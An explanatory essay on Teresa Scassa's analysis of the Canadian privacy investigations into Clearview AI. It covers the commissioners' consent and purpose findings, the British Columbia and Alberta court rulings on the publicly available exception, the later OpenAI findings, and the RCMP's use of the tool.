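# Teresa Scassa on facial recognition and the Clearview AI privacy investigations

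## What did Canada's privacy commissioners find against Clearview AI?

Teresa Scassa is a law professor at the University of Ottawa and holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy. Her faculty page, *Teresa Scassa*, lists the law of data scraping (the automated copying of images and data from web pages) among her current projects. It also lists her past membership of an advisory committee to the federal privacy commissioner. She has written two long blog posts on the Canadian case against Clearview AI, a US company that scraped photographs of faces from the internet and marketed to police a tool for searching them. The first, *Clearview AI and Compliance with Canadian Privacy Laws*, appeared in March 2025, after a British Columbia court had ruled on the case. The second, *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, followed an Alberta ruling in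 May 2025. She also discussed the Alberta ruling that June on the Law Bytes podcast, in *Teresa Scassa on the Alberta Clearview AI Ruling*.

The case starts from *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021; "the joint findings"), a 2 February 2021 report by the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Scassa accepts its conclusions about Clearview. She criticizes Canadian privacy law as "outdated and inadequate" and as hard to enforce against a company that refuses to comply.

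### Which law covers whom

Canada's privacy laws vary by sector and by province. The federal private-sector law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own private-sector laws, which count as "substantially similar" to it. In such provinces, a provincial commissioner enforces the provincial law, as the law firm Torkin Manes explains in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. Alberta's and British Columbia's laws are both called the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). Quebec has a private-sector privacy act and an information technology law with special rules for biometrics, which are body measurements that can identify a person.

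A separate statute, the Privacy Act, governs how federal institutions handle personal information, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. When an RCMP officer ran a face through Clearview's tool, the Privacy Act applied to the RCMP, while different laws applied to Clearview. The federal commissioner investigated the RCMP separately and found in June 2021 that it had broken the Privacy Act (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *RCMP’s use of Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology violated Privacy Act*, 2021).

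The four commissioners took the view that PIPEDA and the provincial laws both applied to the company itself. The three provinces hold nearly half of Canada's population, and a program that copies faces regardless of where people live was bound to include their residents. By investigating together, the commissioners spared themselves and Clearview four overlapping inquiries. The provincial commissioners can issue binding orders, but the federal commissioner can only make recommendations or go to court.

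### How the tool works

Clearview described its system to the commissioners as five components: an image crawler, a store of images, a store of metadata, a neural network and a database of vectors. The crawler visits public web pages and copies any image in which it detects a face, along with the title, description and source link. Clearview said the crawler avoided anything behind a privacy setting and obeyed robots.txt, a file where a site's owner lists pages that automated visitors should skip. Clearview kept everything the crawler copied on its servers indefinitely, even after the original image or link had disappeared from the internet.

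The neural network then computed a face vector for each image, a string of numbers that lets software match one picture of a face with others. Clearview's vectors had 512 data points, which the joint findings describe as representing the lines that make up a face. Each vector was attached to its image in the database.

To identify an unknown person, a police officer uploaded a photograph, which the network turned into a vector in the same way. The system compared that vector with all the stored ones and returned the matching images. The officer saw a list of thumbnails, each with the image's name, its description and a link to the page where the crawler had found it. Clearview said that it stored uploaded photographs separately and that they never appeared in anyone's search results.

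Clearview also stressed that it held no names, addresses or dates of birth for the faces in its database. An officer could still use the tool to find a name, because its links led to the original pages. These might be social media profiles, and the commissioners noted that such pages can contain a good deal of personal information.

### The numbers, and the path to the report

At the time of the investigation, Clearview's database held more than three billion images, including images of children. Nobody knows how many showed people in Canada, because Clearview didn't record which country an image came from. The commissioners thought it a "relative certainty" that the number was in the millions, because Clearview scraped images indiscriminately.

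The commissioners had firmer figures on use within Canada, which came from Clearview. Police forces and other organisations across the country had opened 48 accounts and run thousands of searches. Most accounts were free trials, some of which provincial police services used for months. The number of searches on a single trial account ranged from tens to, in one case, thousands. Only the RCMP paid. Individual officers had opened a significant number of the accounts on their own initiative, according to Biometric Update's *Canada needs biometric surveillance regulation with enforcement powers*. Stevens and Brandusescu (2021), in *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement*, give higher counts of 150 accounts and 3,400 searches for the Canadian police alone, with more than 30 departments using free trials. The figure of 48 is Clearview's own, so it is safer not to treat it as a settled total.

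Clearview became widely known in January 2020 through a *New York Times* investigation (Canadian Civil Liberties Association, 2021). In February, further press reports confirmed that Canadian police forces and private organisations had used the tool. The RCMP acknowledged its own use that month (RCMP, *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner*, 2021), and the four commissioners opened their investigation the same month.

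Clearview began to retreat almost at once. In March 2020 it suspended every Canadian user except the RCMP, and in July it left the Canadian market altogether, which ended the RCMP's access too. The inquiry went on regardless. On 29 October the commissioners sent Clearview a letter with their preliminary findings and the measures they were considering. They met the company on 17 November, and three days later it replied in writing that it disagreed. Only at this late stage, after the letter had arrived, did Clearview argue that Canadian law did not apply to it at all, for want of a real and substantial connection between its activities and Canada. The commissioners rejected the argument and published their report on 2 February 2021. (Scassa places the report late in 2021, but the document itself carries the February date.)

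### What the commissioners concluded

The commissioners first found that Clearview had no consent. All the laws in question require an individual's consent before an organisation collects, uses or discloses personal information, unless an exception applies. How explicit the consent must be depends on the case, and guidelines from the federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners call for express consent where the information is sensitive, where people would not reasonably expect the use, or where a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The commissioners considered facial biometrics particularly sensitive because a face is hard to change and stays with a person for life, and because anyone who holds a template of it can pick that person out from pictures online. People who posted photographs, or whose friends posted them, had no reason to expect that a company would use the pictures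 for identification. Clearview should therefore have obtained express consent before collecting anyone's image, and it acknowledged that it had never asked for consent.

The commissioners also treated copying a photograph as one collection of personal information and computing a face vector from it as a further collection and use. On this view, someone who was content for others to copy a holiday snapshot would still not have agreed to the biometric record that Clearview made from it.

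Second, no exception excused the lack of consent. Clearview relied on the publicly available exception in PIPEDA and the Alberta and British Columbia laws, which lets organisations use certain published personal information without consent. The commissioners held that the exception covers only sources listed in regulations, and that social media are not among them. Quebec's private-sector act has no such exception. It excludes only information that is public "by law", and no Quebec statute makes a photograph public merely because someone posted it online.

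The third finding would have stood even if Clearview had won on the second. Canadian privacy laws also contain an appropriate-purpose test, which asks whether a reasonable person, knowing the circumstances, would find an organisation's reason for using personal information acceptable. Clearview said its purpose was to help the police. The commissioners saw a private company conducting mass identification and surveillance for profit. Most of the people affected would never have anything to do with a crime, and the commissioners held that even consent could not make the purpose appropriate. Adding a consent form therefore would not have resolved their objection to the business itself.

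The last finding concerned only Quebec, whose information technology law requires anyone who uses biometrics to verify or confirm a person's identity to get that person's express consent and to tell the province's Commission d'accès à l'information that a biometric database exists. Clearview had done neither. It argued that it had built nothing in Quebec, since all its activities took place in the United States. The commission replied that a company does business in Quebec if it offers its service there and collects Quebecers' information, regardless of where its servers are.

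The joint findings list the provisions that Clearview contravened under each law:

| Law | Consent | Purpose | Reporting the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (federal) | Section 6.1; Principle 4.3 of Schedule 1 | Section 5(3) | – |
| Alberta's PIPA | Section 7(1) | Sections 11, 16 and 19 | – |
| British Columbia's PIPA | Sections 6 to 8 | Sections 11, 14 and 17 | – |
| Quebec's private-sector act | Sections 6 and 12 to 14 | Section 4 | – |
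| Quebec's information technology law | Section 44 | – | Section 45 |

### Three recommendations and Clearview's reply

The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop offering its facial recognition service to clients in Canada, stop collecting, using and disclosing images and face vectors of people in Canada, and delete those it already held. They asked the company to confirm that it would not return to the Canadian market, and to explain how and when it would carry out the other two steps.

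Clearview's substantive defence was that any harm to Canadians was hypothetical. It said the harm from a Clearview search was comparable to the harm from someone typing a person's name into Google. It described its product as essentially a search engine for images and asked why the commissioners were "treating them differently from other search engines". It said that no user could browse the whole database and that, even if the contents leaked, the pictures were already online and the vectors would be useless outside its own app. It weighed this risk, which it considered slight, against cases of murder, child sexual exploitation and terrorism in which it said the tool had helped the police.

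The commissioners did not address the comparison with Google. They said that they were investigating Clearview's practices and would express no opinion on any other organisation's duties. Regulators normally confine themselves to the case before them, but this left open how a company that indexes the web for ordinary searches differs legally from one that indexes it for faces. An Alberta judge returned to that question in 2025.

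The commissioners found that false or misapplied matches could damage people's reputations. More fundamentally, they held that Clearview's practice harmed everyone in society by placing them under continual surveillance. Clearview said that it offered the police possible matches "just as witnesses provide potential identification in a line-up", and that any later mistake was the police's responsibility. In the news release *Clearview AI’s Unlawful Practices Represented Mass Surveillance of Canadians, Commissioners Say* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 3 February 2021), Daniel Therrien, the federal commissioner at the time, objected that the tool kept millions of people who would never be implicated in a crime "continually in a police lineup". His objection covers everyone in the database, most of whom would count as unharmed if the only harm considered were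 harm to the people a search identifies, as in Clearview's argument.

Clearview responded to the recommendations with a counter-offer. It was "prepared to consider" staying out of Canada for two more years while the commissioners wrote guidelines on artificial intelligence. In the meantime, it asked them to suspend the investigation and publish nothing. During the suspension, it would use its best efforts to limit the collection and distribution of images that it could identify as Canadian. Since Clearview did not record where its images came from, that promise might have covered very few Canadian images. The commissioners declined the offer and published their findings, partly to clarify the rules for other companies with similar plans. They added that they would use their other powers if Clearview kept refusing the recommendations. The three provincial commissioners later issued orders,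 and the British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld that province's decision on 18 February 2026, as the law firm BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) reports.

### What they left undecided

The commissioners were concerned about the accuracy of Clearview's system, although they carried out no technical test of it and made no finding on it. They accepted that facial recognition has legitimate uses, such as investigating serious crimes. But a system can miss a person who is in the database (a false negative), which mostly affects the user, or match two different people (a false positive), which can lead the police to investigate or detain an innocent person. The commissioners cited research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which false positives were often 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and Black faces than for white faces.

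The size of the database makes this worse. A matcher that wrongly paired only one face in ten million would still produce about 300 wrong candidates in a single search of three billion images (this calculation is not the commissioners').

Clearview answered doubts about its tool's accuracy with a test it had commissioned from an independent panel. Using what Clearview said was the method of an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the panel reported 100 per cent accuracy. The ACLU's team called the study "misleading" and complained to Clearview, which replied that its critics had failed to show how. The commissioners did not settle the dispute, but remarked that the technology was proprietary and closed to most researchers, so outsiders could hardly check such a claim. Accuracy had little bearing on their findings. They weighed misidentification as one of the harms under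 the appropriate-purpose test, but Clearview would have lacked consent even if its tool had made no errors.

They also did not assess Clearview's data security safeguards, which were outside the scope of the investigation. They did note that the company had announced two breaches in 2020, one in February that leaked its client list and one in April in which someone obtained its source code. A biometric database is an attractive target, and people whose face vectors are stolen cannot change their faces the way they would change a password.

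The commissioners also did not rule on whether Clearview had broken its contracts with the websites it scraped. Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn had all sent letters demanding that it stop, saying their terms of service forbade scraping. Clearview told the companies that the First Amendment to the US Constitution gave it a right to scrape public information, and told the commissioners that contract terms were irrelevant to their inquiry. The commissioners disagreed, writing that if Clearview had breached a platform's terms by scraping, this would be a further reason to find its purposes inappropriate.

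## Does posting a photograph online make it free to collect?

Clearview took its pictures from pages that anyone could open, and it argued that this alone freed it from having to ask for consent. The argument depends on a few lines in the regulations that list which sources count as "publicly available", such as telephone directories and public registries. Clearview relied on the entry for publications. Scassa sets out the federal and Alberta versions, and the British Columbia Court of Appeal quotes that province's:

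| | PIPEDA regulations, s. 1(e) | Alberta regulation, s. 7(e) | British Columbia regulation, s. 6(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "a publication, including a magazine, book or newspaper" | "a publication, including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper" | "a printed or electronic publication", with the same three examples |
| Access | Available to the public | Available to the public | Available to the public |
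| Who supplied the information | The individual "has provided" it | It is "reasonable to assume" that the individual provided it | No condition |

Clearview emphasized the extra words in Alberta's rule, "but not limited to", and argued that they left its list open even if the federal list was closed. For photographs, the difference in the last row matters at least as much. The federal rule requires that the person in the picture actually supplied it, while Alberta's requires only that it be reasonable to assume they did.

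### Is a web page a publication?

Clearview told the commissioners that the definition of a publication "could hardly be broader" and covered public blogs, public social media and every other public website. It said that if the wording was ambiguous, the commissioners had to read it in line with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, whose section 2(b) protects freedom of expression. On this view, people who had made their pictures public could no longer reasonably expect privacy in them, so nothing justified restricting what Clearview did with them.

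In the joint findings, the commissioners answered that courts treat privacy legislation as quasi-constitutional, meaning that the rights it protects are more fundamental than those in an ordinary statute, so they read the rights broadly and the exceptions narrowly. They also distinguished social media pages from books and newspapers, because a page's content changes constantly and its owner can edit it, delete it or restrict who sees it. If every public page counted as a publication, people would lose that control to anyone with a crawler. Even if such pages did count, the federal and Alberta exceptions would not cover pictures uploaded by someone other than the person pictured, and a program copying billions of faces was bound to collect many of those.

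Quebec's law has no such exception. Clearview argued that one had to be implied, because otherwise the law would violate freedom of expression. Quebec's commission declined to consider this constitutional claim because Clearview had not given the province's attorney general the notice required by the rules of procedure.

Sookman, Glover and Bildfell criticized the commissioners' reading on the blog of the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. PIPEDA's purpose clause mentions both the individual's right of privacy and the needs of organisations, and they argued that the exceptions to consent are part of that balance and deserve as fair a reading as the rights. They found that none of the cases the commissioners cited held that PIPEDA's exceptions to consent must be read narrowly. In one of those cases, *Lavigne*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that quasi-constitutional status was only one indicator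 of a statute's meaning and "not conclusive in itself".

Sookman and colleagues' best evidence comes from the government's own explanation of the federal regulations. Organisations had asked whether "publication" included internet media, and the government added "in printed or electronic form" to clarify the point. It is therefore hard to argue that the drafters had only paper in mind. The explanation doesn't settle whether a Facebook profile counts as a publication, since the regulations predate Facebook. Sookman and colleagues also pointed out that newspapers now update their websites all day, so changing content doesn't distinguish social media from the examples listed in the regulations.

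They conceded, however, that the exception wouldn't cover pictures that other people had uploaded, and that even pictures within it could be used only for an appropriate purpose. So their criticism is mainly about how the commissioners read the word "publication", and Clearview could still have lost the case if it had won on that point.

### Scassa's case against a wider exception

Scassa took up the question years before Clearview became known. She wrote *Privacy and Publicly Available Personal Information* while the Supreme Court was preparing to hear a case about a union that had collected information on people at a picket line. In that case, Alberta's Court of Appeal had called the province's exception for publicly available information "artificially narrow", and Scassa asked whether it should be widened to cover anything in public view, online or off.

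Scassa thought that posting a photograph online should not make it free to collect. She distinguished personal information from private information. In a criminal case or a lawsuit over an invasion of privacy, a court may ask whether someone could reasonably expect to go unobserved. Data protection law is instead meant to give people some control over what organisations do with information about them, whether or not it is secret. If information stopped being personal once it was public, the law would not need an exception for publicly available information.

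Scassa argued that the existing exceptions are tolerable because one can usually tell why the information was published, and someone is accountable for publishing it. A telephone company, for instance, must let customers keep their numbers out of the directory. Social media posts have neither safeguard. One person posts baby pictures for the grandparents, another posts to impress friends or find work, and a company copying the page can't tell why. Many users are children, and friends post pictures of each other without asking. Scassa called it "an open question" whether blogs and social media posts were publications under the existing wording, but she saw good reasons not to treat them as publications.

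She proposed writing exceptions for particular purposes instead. PIPEDA already had some, including for investigations and debt collection, and a legislature could add one to let unions record picket lines. She also noted that the law already uses a sliding scale of consent. A court could treat something a person had chosen to post openly as less sensitive, so implied consent or a chance to opt out might be enough. This would have helped Clearview little, because the commissioners considered face vectors highly sensitive.

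Scassa also warned that if one jurisdiction widened the exception, the same information would have very different protection in another. In 2025 an Alberta judge widened that province's exception.

### What the courts decided

The provincial commissioners' orders reached the courts through judicial review, in which a judge usually upholds an official's decision if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have decided differently. This deference applies to how a commissioner interprets a regulation, but not to whether the regulation is constitutional.

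In December 2024, Justice Shergill of the British Columbia Supreme Court upheld the narrow reading as reasonable. According to Scassa, Clearview had argued that people who post photographs choose to give them up to the public domain. The judge preferred the view, from a recent Supreme Court of Canada decision, that someone may disclose information for a limited purpose and still expect privacy in it.

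The British Columbia Court of Appeal agreed in February 2026. Justice Iyer, writing for all three judges, reasoned that anything added to a list of magazines, books and newspapers must be of the same kind. Authors create most of the content in those publications, whereas users create most of the content on a social media site. Letting readers comment on a news article doesn't make them its main authors. This distinction is better than the commissioners' point about changing content because it still holds now that newspapers have moved online.

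Clearview also made an argument about balance much like that of Sookman and colleagues. Justice Iyer answered that the statute weighs an individual's right against an organisation's need, not against a competing right. She took this from a 2024 Federal Court of Appeal decision about Facebook. The Supreme Court has since agreed to review that decision, so the point may not be settled. In British Columbia, Clearview had raised the Charter only as a guide to interpretation. The court held that the Charter can be used this way only where a provision is ambiguous, and that the commissioner had reasonably seen no ambiguity here.

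In Alberta, Clearview also asked the Court of King's Bench to declare the restriction unconstitutional. In May 2025, Justice Feasby ruled that the commissioner's narrow reading of the rule was reasonable, but that the rule, read that way, violated the Charter.

He accepted that scraping by a bot can be protected expression when it is part of a process that conveys meaning to someone. He then had to decide whether section 1 of the Charter, which allows justified limits on rights, permitted the rule. A limit must serve a pressing objective by means rationally connected to it, restrict the right no more than necessary, and do more good than harm. Clearview conceded that the rule had a pressing objective and was rationally connected to it. The rule failed the other two requirements because of its effect on search engines such as Google.

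According to the judgment extracts in Sookman (2025), Justice Feasby found that ordinary search engines also collect and disclose personal information from public pages. The exception was "source-based, not purpose-based", so if social media pages did not qualify as a source for Clearview, they did not qualify for Google either. Read literally, the law required a search engine to get consent from everyone whose picture it indexed in Alberta. The commissioner pointed out that website operators can opt out of Google's index. Justice Feasby agreed that this distinguished Google from Clearview, but an opt-out did not remove the legal duty to get consent. He saw no justification for imposing that duty on search engines, which Albertans rely on to find information and express themselves.

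As a remedy, the judge struck out the phrase beginning "including, but not limited to", which gave magazines, books and newspapers as examples. That left only the word "publication", which he took to mean "something that has been intentionally made public". Clearview won this constitutional point because of the harm to a business that the judge considered quite unlike Clearview's.

Scassa attributes the split between the provinces to the slight difference in Alberta's wording. But the judge objected that confining the list to traditional media makes the law catch search engines, and that objection seems to apply equally to the federal and British Columbia rules. Sookman thinks the judge's reasoning arguably extends to PIPEDA. The difference in what Clearview asked each court to do looks more important than the difference in wording.

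### The belt and the suspenders

None of this saved Clearview, because Alberta's law also has an appropriate-purpose test, which applies even when an organisation needs no consent. Justice Feasby, who had just loosened the consent requirement, compared that requirement and the purpose test to a belt and suspenders, because if one gives way the other still holds.

Under that test, the commissioners consider how sensitive the information is, whether the organisation has a legitimate need for it, and whether collecting it would meet that need. They then ask whether a less invasive method would work as well at similar cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. Justice Feasby found it reasonable to conclude that Clearview failed the test. He added that the result did not threaten the rest of the internet, because the test looks at each organisation separately. A commercial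 motive does not by itself make a purpose unreasonable, but it may count against a company that exploits pictures people meant for family and friends.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal reached the same result. Clearview argued that the commissioner had mistaken its purpose, which it said was to help the police. Justice Iyer replied that a company does not have a law enforcement purpose just because it sells information to the police, and noted that Clearview had disclaimed responsibility for what the police did with its matches.

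The Alberta ruling weakens one part of the commissioners' reasoning. They had counted the lack of consent itself as a reason why Clearview's purposes were inappropriate, but that reason largely no longer applies to pictures that people posted of themselves. Sookman and colleagues had wanted the commissioners to test Clearview's strongest case, a set of images that needed no consent. The Alberta judgment comes close to that test, and Clearview lost on the remaining grounds, such as the indiscriminate scale of the copying and the risk of harm to people who had nothing to do with any crime.

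### Two photographs under the Alberta rule

Suppose you post a portrait of yourself on a public page without using privacy settings, and a friend posts a picture of you at a party on theirs. A search engine indexes both photographs, and a face-search company like Clearview copies them and computes face vectors from them, all without anyone asking for your consent.

| Photograph and user | Original Alberta rule | Rule after May 2025 |
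|---|---|---|
| Your portrait, search engine | Unlawful without consent | Lawful: you made it public, and the purpose is very probably appropriate |
| Your portrait, face-search company | Unlawful on consent and on purpose | Unlawful on purpose |
| Friend's picture, search engine | Unlawful without consent | Doubtful: you did not provide the picture |
| Friend's picture, face-search company | Unlawful on consent and on purpose | Unlawful on purpose, and probably on consent |

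The third row is the difficult case. Justice Feasby wrote as if anything posted without privacy settings could now be used without consent, and he clearly meant to free search engines from having to ask. But he left in place the second half of the Alberta rule, which requires that it be reasonable to assume the person supplied the information. That is hardly a reasonable assumption about a picture of you on someone else's page, so on a strict reading, a search engine still needs your consent to index it.

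Even under the altered rule, the face-search company in the second row arguably still needs consent to compute a face vector from the portrait you posted, because the commissioners count that as a separate collection.

### Why Scassa calls it a partial solution

Scassa sees the same gap. Other people post much of what is online about a person, including party photographs, gossip, accusations and images shared without consent. The altered exception doesn't properly cover this material. The appropriate-purpose test is the only check on the material the exception does cover, and companies don't have to assess the risks before they start scraping.

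Scassa would prefer a legitimate-interest exception like the one in the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate reason that the individual's interests do not override. She would attach governance duties to the exception, such as a privacy impact assessment, in which an organisation identifies the risks in advance and works out how to reduce them. Whether a company could collect a photograph without consent would then depend mainly on why it wants the information and how it protects people, and much less on who uploaded the picture or whether the web page resembles a magazine.

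Her earlier proposal was also based on purpose instead of source, but it required the legislature to approve each purpose individually. Under a general exception, the company first decides whether its own purpose qualifies, which makes the governance duties essential. Such an exception would not necessarily permit Clearview's practices. Scassa notes that data protection authorities in Europe and elsewhere overwhelmingly found that Clearview had broken their laws, and in the EU those laws already included a legitimate-interest rule.

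### Training data and the OpenAI findings

Scassa thought the training of generative AI was a better comparison for Clearview's scraping than Google's search engine. The Alberta judgment doesn't rule on AI training. "Reading between the lines", she inferred that Justice Feasby might well find that scraping for this purpose falls within the widened exception and that the purpose is appropriate. She considered it "fundamentally impractical" to require consent for this use.

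A year later the same four commissioners published their findings on OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the company has since retired. The commissioners agreed with half of Scassa's inference, accepting that developing and running ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. But they found that the collection failed the appropriate-purpose test because OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed. Its training data ran to trillions of words, and the company had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children.

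The commissioners disagreed with Scassa's inference about consent. OpenAI relied mainly on implied consent, and they added that the publicly available exception would not have helped it. For Alberta, they pointed to the half of the rule that Justice Feasby had left unchanged. They reasoned that much of the scraped information probably came from third parties, so one could not assume that the people concerned had provided it, a gap Scassa had identified.

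OpenAI also quoted the judge's remark that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The commissioners answered that such people may expect less privacy but still expect some. Search engines were long established, but hardly anyone posting before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have foreseen that their words would train a chatbot.

The commissioners then disagreed about the outcome, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The federal commissioner declared the complaint "conditionally resolved", partly because OpenAI now masks names and other identifiers in its training data and partly because the public now knows more about how companies train such models. The second reason is uncomfortable because it means a practice can become more acceptable simply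 by becoming familiar. Quebec's commission considered the consent issue unresolved. Alberta's and British Columbia's commissioners found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it, and that the new safeguards did not make up for this.

Scassa's inference was about how a judge would rule, so the commissioners' findings do not refute it, and a court may still agree with her. Justice Feasby had remarked that the government could easily amend the regulation if it disliked his solution. In May 2026 the commissioners were still citing his ruling and applying the condition he had left in place. Alberta's exception, as written, is now wider than the federal one, but Alberta's commissioner took a stricter view of OpenAI than the federal commissioner did.

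## What limits apply to the police and shops that use facial recognition?

The findings against Clearview did not cover its customers. Daniel Therrien, the federal privacy commissioner, investigated the RCMP separately. *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021) is his report to Parliament, dated 10 June 2021. Besides enforcing federal law, the RCMP polices all three territories, eight of the ten provinces and more than 150 municipalities under contract, so its practices affect much of the country.

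The investigation began with a complaint in late January 2020 from Charlie Angus, a member of Parliament from northern Ontario, who did not yet know whether the RCMP used Clearview. Angus feared that the police could use such a tool to identify and profile people at Indigenous-led protests against resource projects. He wanted judges to oversee any use of it.

### 78 uses and 521 searches

The RCMP bought two Clearview licences in October 2019. When the commissioner's office asked on 29 January 2020 whether it was using Clearview, the RCMP said it was not, and promised to assess the privacy risks before it adopted any facial recognition. The staff who answered had consulted the force's technical experts, none of whom knew that colleagues in five divisions were using the tool. The RCMP corrected its answer in February, after news reports that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which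 included the RCMP. The commissioner's office then recommended that the RCMP stop using the tool during the investigation. The RCMP replied that it would continue to use it in its National Child Exploitation Crime Centre and in other urgent cases.

The centre held the two paid licences, and RCMP members had also opened 17 free trial accounts. In May 2020 the RCMP reported 78 uses: 19 to identify victims, 14 to find known suspects who were evading the police, and 45 to run tests on officers' own faces, consenting people or objects. Clearview's records listed 521 searches, only 33 of them from accounts labelled for victim identification.

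The RCMP explained that one use could involve several searches, for example with pictures of the same child at different ages or in different light. It added that it could no longer trace individual searches because it had lost access to Clearview in July. The commissioner pointed out that the RCMP still had full access when it gave the figure of 78.

Therrien concluded that the RCMP had not accounted for about 85 per cent of its searches. That percentage matches a comparison of 78 uses with 521 searches. The counts would agree if each use took between six and seven searches, which Therrien accepted was conceivable but said did not amount to an accounting. The 85 per cent therefore measures unexplained searches and doesn't establish how many were improper.

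The report also suggested that the lack of recorded professional purposes was evidence of unprofessional use. The RCMP's statement that it tracked queries only when they supported an investigation gives this some support, but an untracked search could also have been an innocent test. The records are stronger evidence against the RCMP's public statement that it used Clearview mainly to find and rescue abused children, since only about 6 per cent of the searches came from the victim identification accounts.

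### Must the police check how a supplier got its data?

Section 4 of the Privacy Act bars a federal institution from collecting personal information "unless it relates directly to an operating program or activity of the institution". The commissioner reasoned that the RCMP collected personal information whenever Clearview's tool showed an officer matching faces, and that the officer could collect more by following the links. The commissioner and the RCMP agreed that investigating crime is an RCMP activity, but disagreed about whether section 4 permits the RCMP to collect information that its supplier obtained illegally.

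Therrien reasoned that an institution's "program or activity" includes only what the institution may lawfully do. Clearview had broken Canadian privacy laws by collecting its images, so obtaining them from Clearview under contract fell outside any legitimate RCMP activity. Otherwise, he argued, public bodies could carry out their mandates while rewarding companies that break the law.

The RCMP replied that section 4 does not expressly require it to confirm that a private supplier had authority to collect the information. It relied on its common law powers and on its statutory duties to prevent crime and catch offenders. Clearview had told the RCMP that all the images were publicly available, and the RCMP considered this assurance enough. It said that checking every supplier would be an unreasonable burden because it had no expertise in PIPEDA. It accepted that "apparent unlawfulness" by a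 supplier could matter, but saw none in this case.

The RCMP has the better argument on the wording alone. Section 4 refers to the institution's own activities and doesn't mention suppliers. Requiring the RCMP to act lawfully doesn't by itself make its conduct unlawful whenever a supplier breaks the law. Therrien filled that gap with an argument about the rule of law and the incentives for suppliers. This is a good argument for a rule that covers suppliers' conduct, but it less clearly shows that Parliament has already enacted one. He also urged Parliament to amend the Act to clarify that the RCMP must ensure that the third parties it collects information from have acted lawfully. That request suggests that the present text is open to dispute, though a regulator may ask for clarification just to settle the matter.

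The RCMP's practical objection is much weaker. One of the sources of authority it cited was a regulation that requires its officers to enforce all Acts of Parliament, including PIPEDA. It could also have asked the commissioner's office, which federal policy already required it to notify of plans that might affect Canadians' privacy. The RCMP still denied any legal duty to assess its suppliers' compliance with privacy law, but it agreed to carry out full assessments, which is hard to reconcile with calling the task unreasonable.

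When the RCMP bought its licences in October 2019, the four commissioners had not yet begun to investigate Clearview, so the RCMP could more plausibly say that nothing looked unlawful. It could hardly say so after they opened their investigation in February 2020, yet it kept its access until Clearview left Canada that July. A duty to make reasonable inquiries, and to stop when serious doubts arise, would fit these facts well. Under Therrien's stricter finding, the RCMP's breach follows from Clearview's whether or not the RCMP made inquiries, so a police force that checked carefully but reached the wrong answer would still contravene section 4.

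### Limits that do not depend on the supplier

Even if Clearview had collected every image lawfully, the RCMP would still have needed legal authority to search them. Courts use a test from the *Waterfield* case to decide whether the common law authorizes a police action. They ask whether the action falls within the general scope of a police duty, and then whether it is a justifiable use of the powers that go with that duty. To answer the second question, they consider how important the duty is to the public, whether interfering with people's liberty is necessary, and how far the interference goes.

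Therrien described searching billions of images of people innocent of any crime as "a major and substantial intrusion by the state", so the police had to ask, at a minimum, whether an investigation reasonably needed a service like Clearview AI's and whether the benefit justified the intrusion. He said the RCMP could not show that it had considered even the first question for the searches it had not explained.

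The Charter also protects people from unreasonable searches. Police conduct a search when they collect information that a person could reasonably expect to be private, and being in public doesn't remove that expectation altogether. The ICLMG, a Canadian civil liberties coalition, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *R. v. Jarvis* that privacy "is not an all-or-nothing concept". Therrien said the RCMP should have seen the need for a Charter assessment, but made no finding that it had violated the Charter.

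### How the RCMP lost track

The RCMP had no local or national system for recording which new investigative tools its members were trying. Members could experiment with approval from local supervisors, who also decided whether a tool needed a privacy impact assessment. The force mentioned considering such assessments only in its information technology manuals, and it had no training material on how to carry them out. The RCMP did not suggest that anyone who opened a trial account had broken an internal rule.

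Stevens and Brandusescu argue that technology companies and police forces in Canada take advantage of weak procurement rules as well as weak privacy law. A free trial can avoid controls that apply only to purchases, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada said the RCMP should build in checks, including for pilots and trial services. But the RCMP's two paid licences had not triggered an assessment either.

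The RCMP first considered an assessment on 6 February 2020, four months after it bought the licences. From March to June it filled in a checklist to find out whether it needed one. It had not begun the assessment when Clearview withdrew in July.

The RCMP tightened its rules during the investigation. A directive dated 5 March 2020 allowed facial recognition only in urgent cases, either to identify victims of child sexual exploitation or when someone faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Senior officers had to approve each request. The RCMP also centralized its accounts and began auditing their use.

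The RCMP said it had asked Clearview to keep uploaded photographs for only 45 days, and after that a low-resolution thumbnail for six months, but it did not show that any contract contained these terms. Clearview's standard terms of service and privacy policy governed both the paid and the trial accounts.

Therrien recommended that within 12 months the RCMP train everyone who decides on new ways of collecting information, track those methods across the force, and assess them before use. He also asked for clear rules on who may approve a new method, and for monitoring to catch unauthorized use. The RCMP accepted all the recommendations but rejected the finding that it had broken the law. It had already set up a National Technology Onboarding Program in March 2021 to identify and assess new techniques. Therrien classed the complaint as "well-founded and conditionally resolved", although the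 RCMP had not committed to his reading of section 4.

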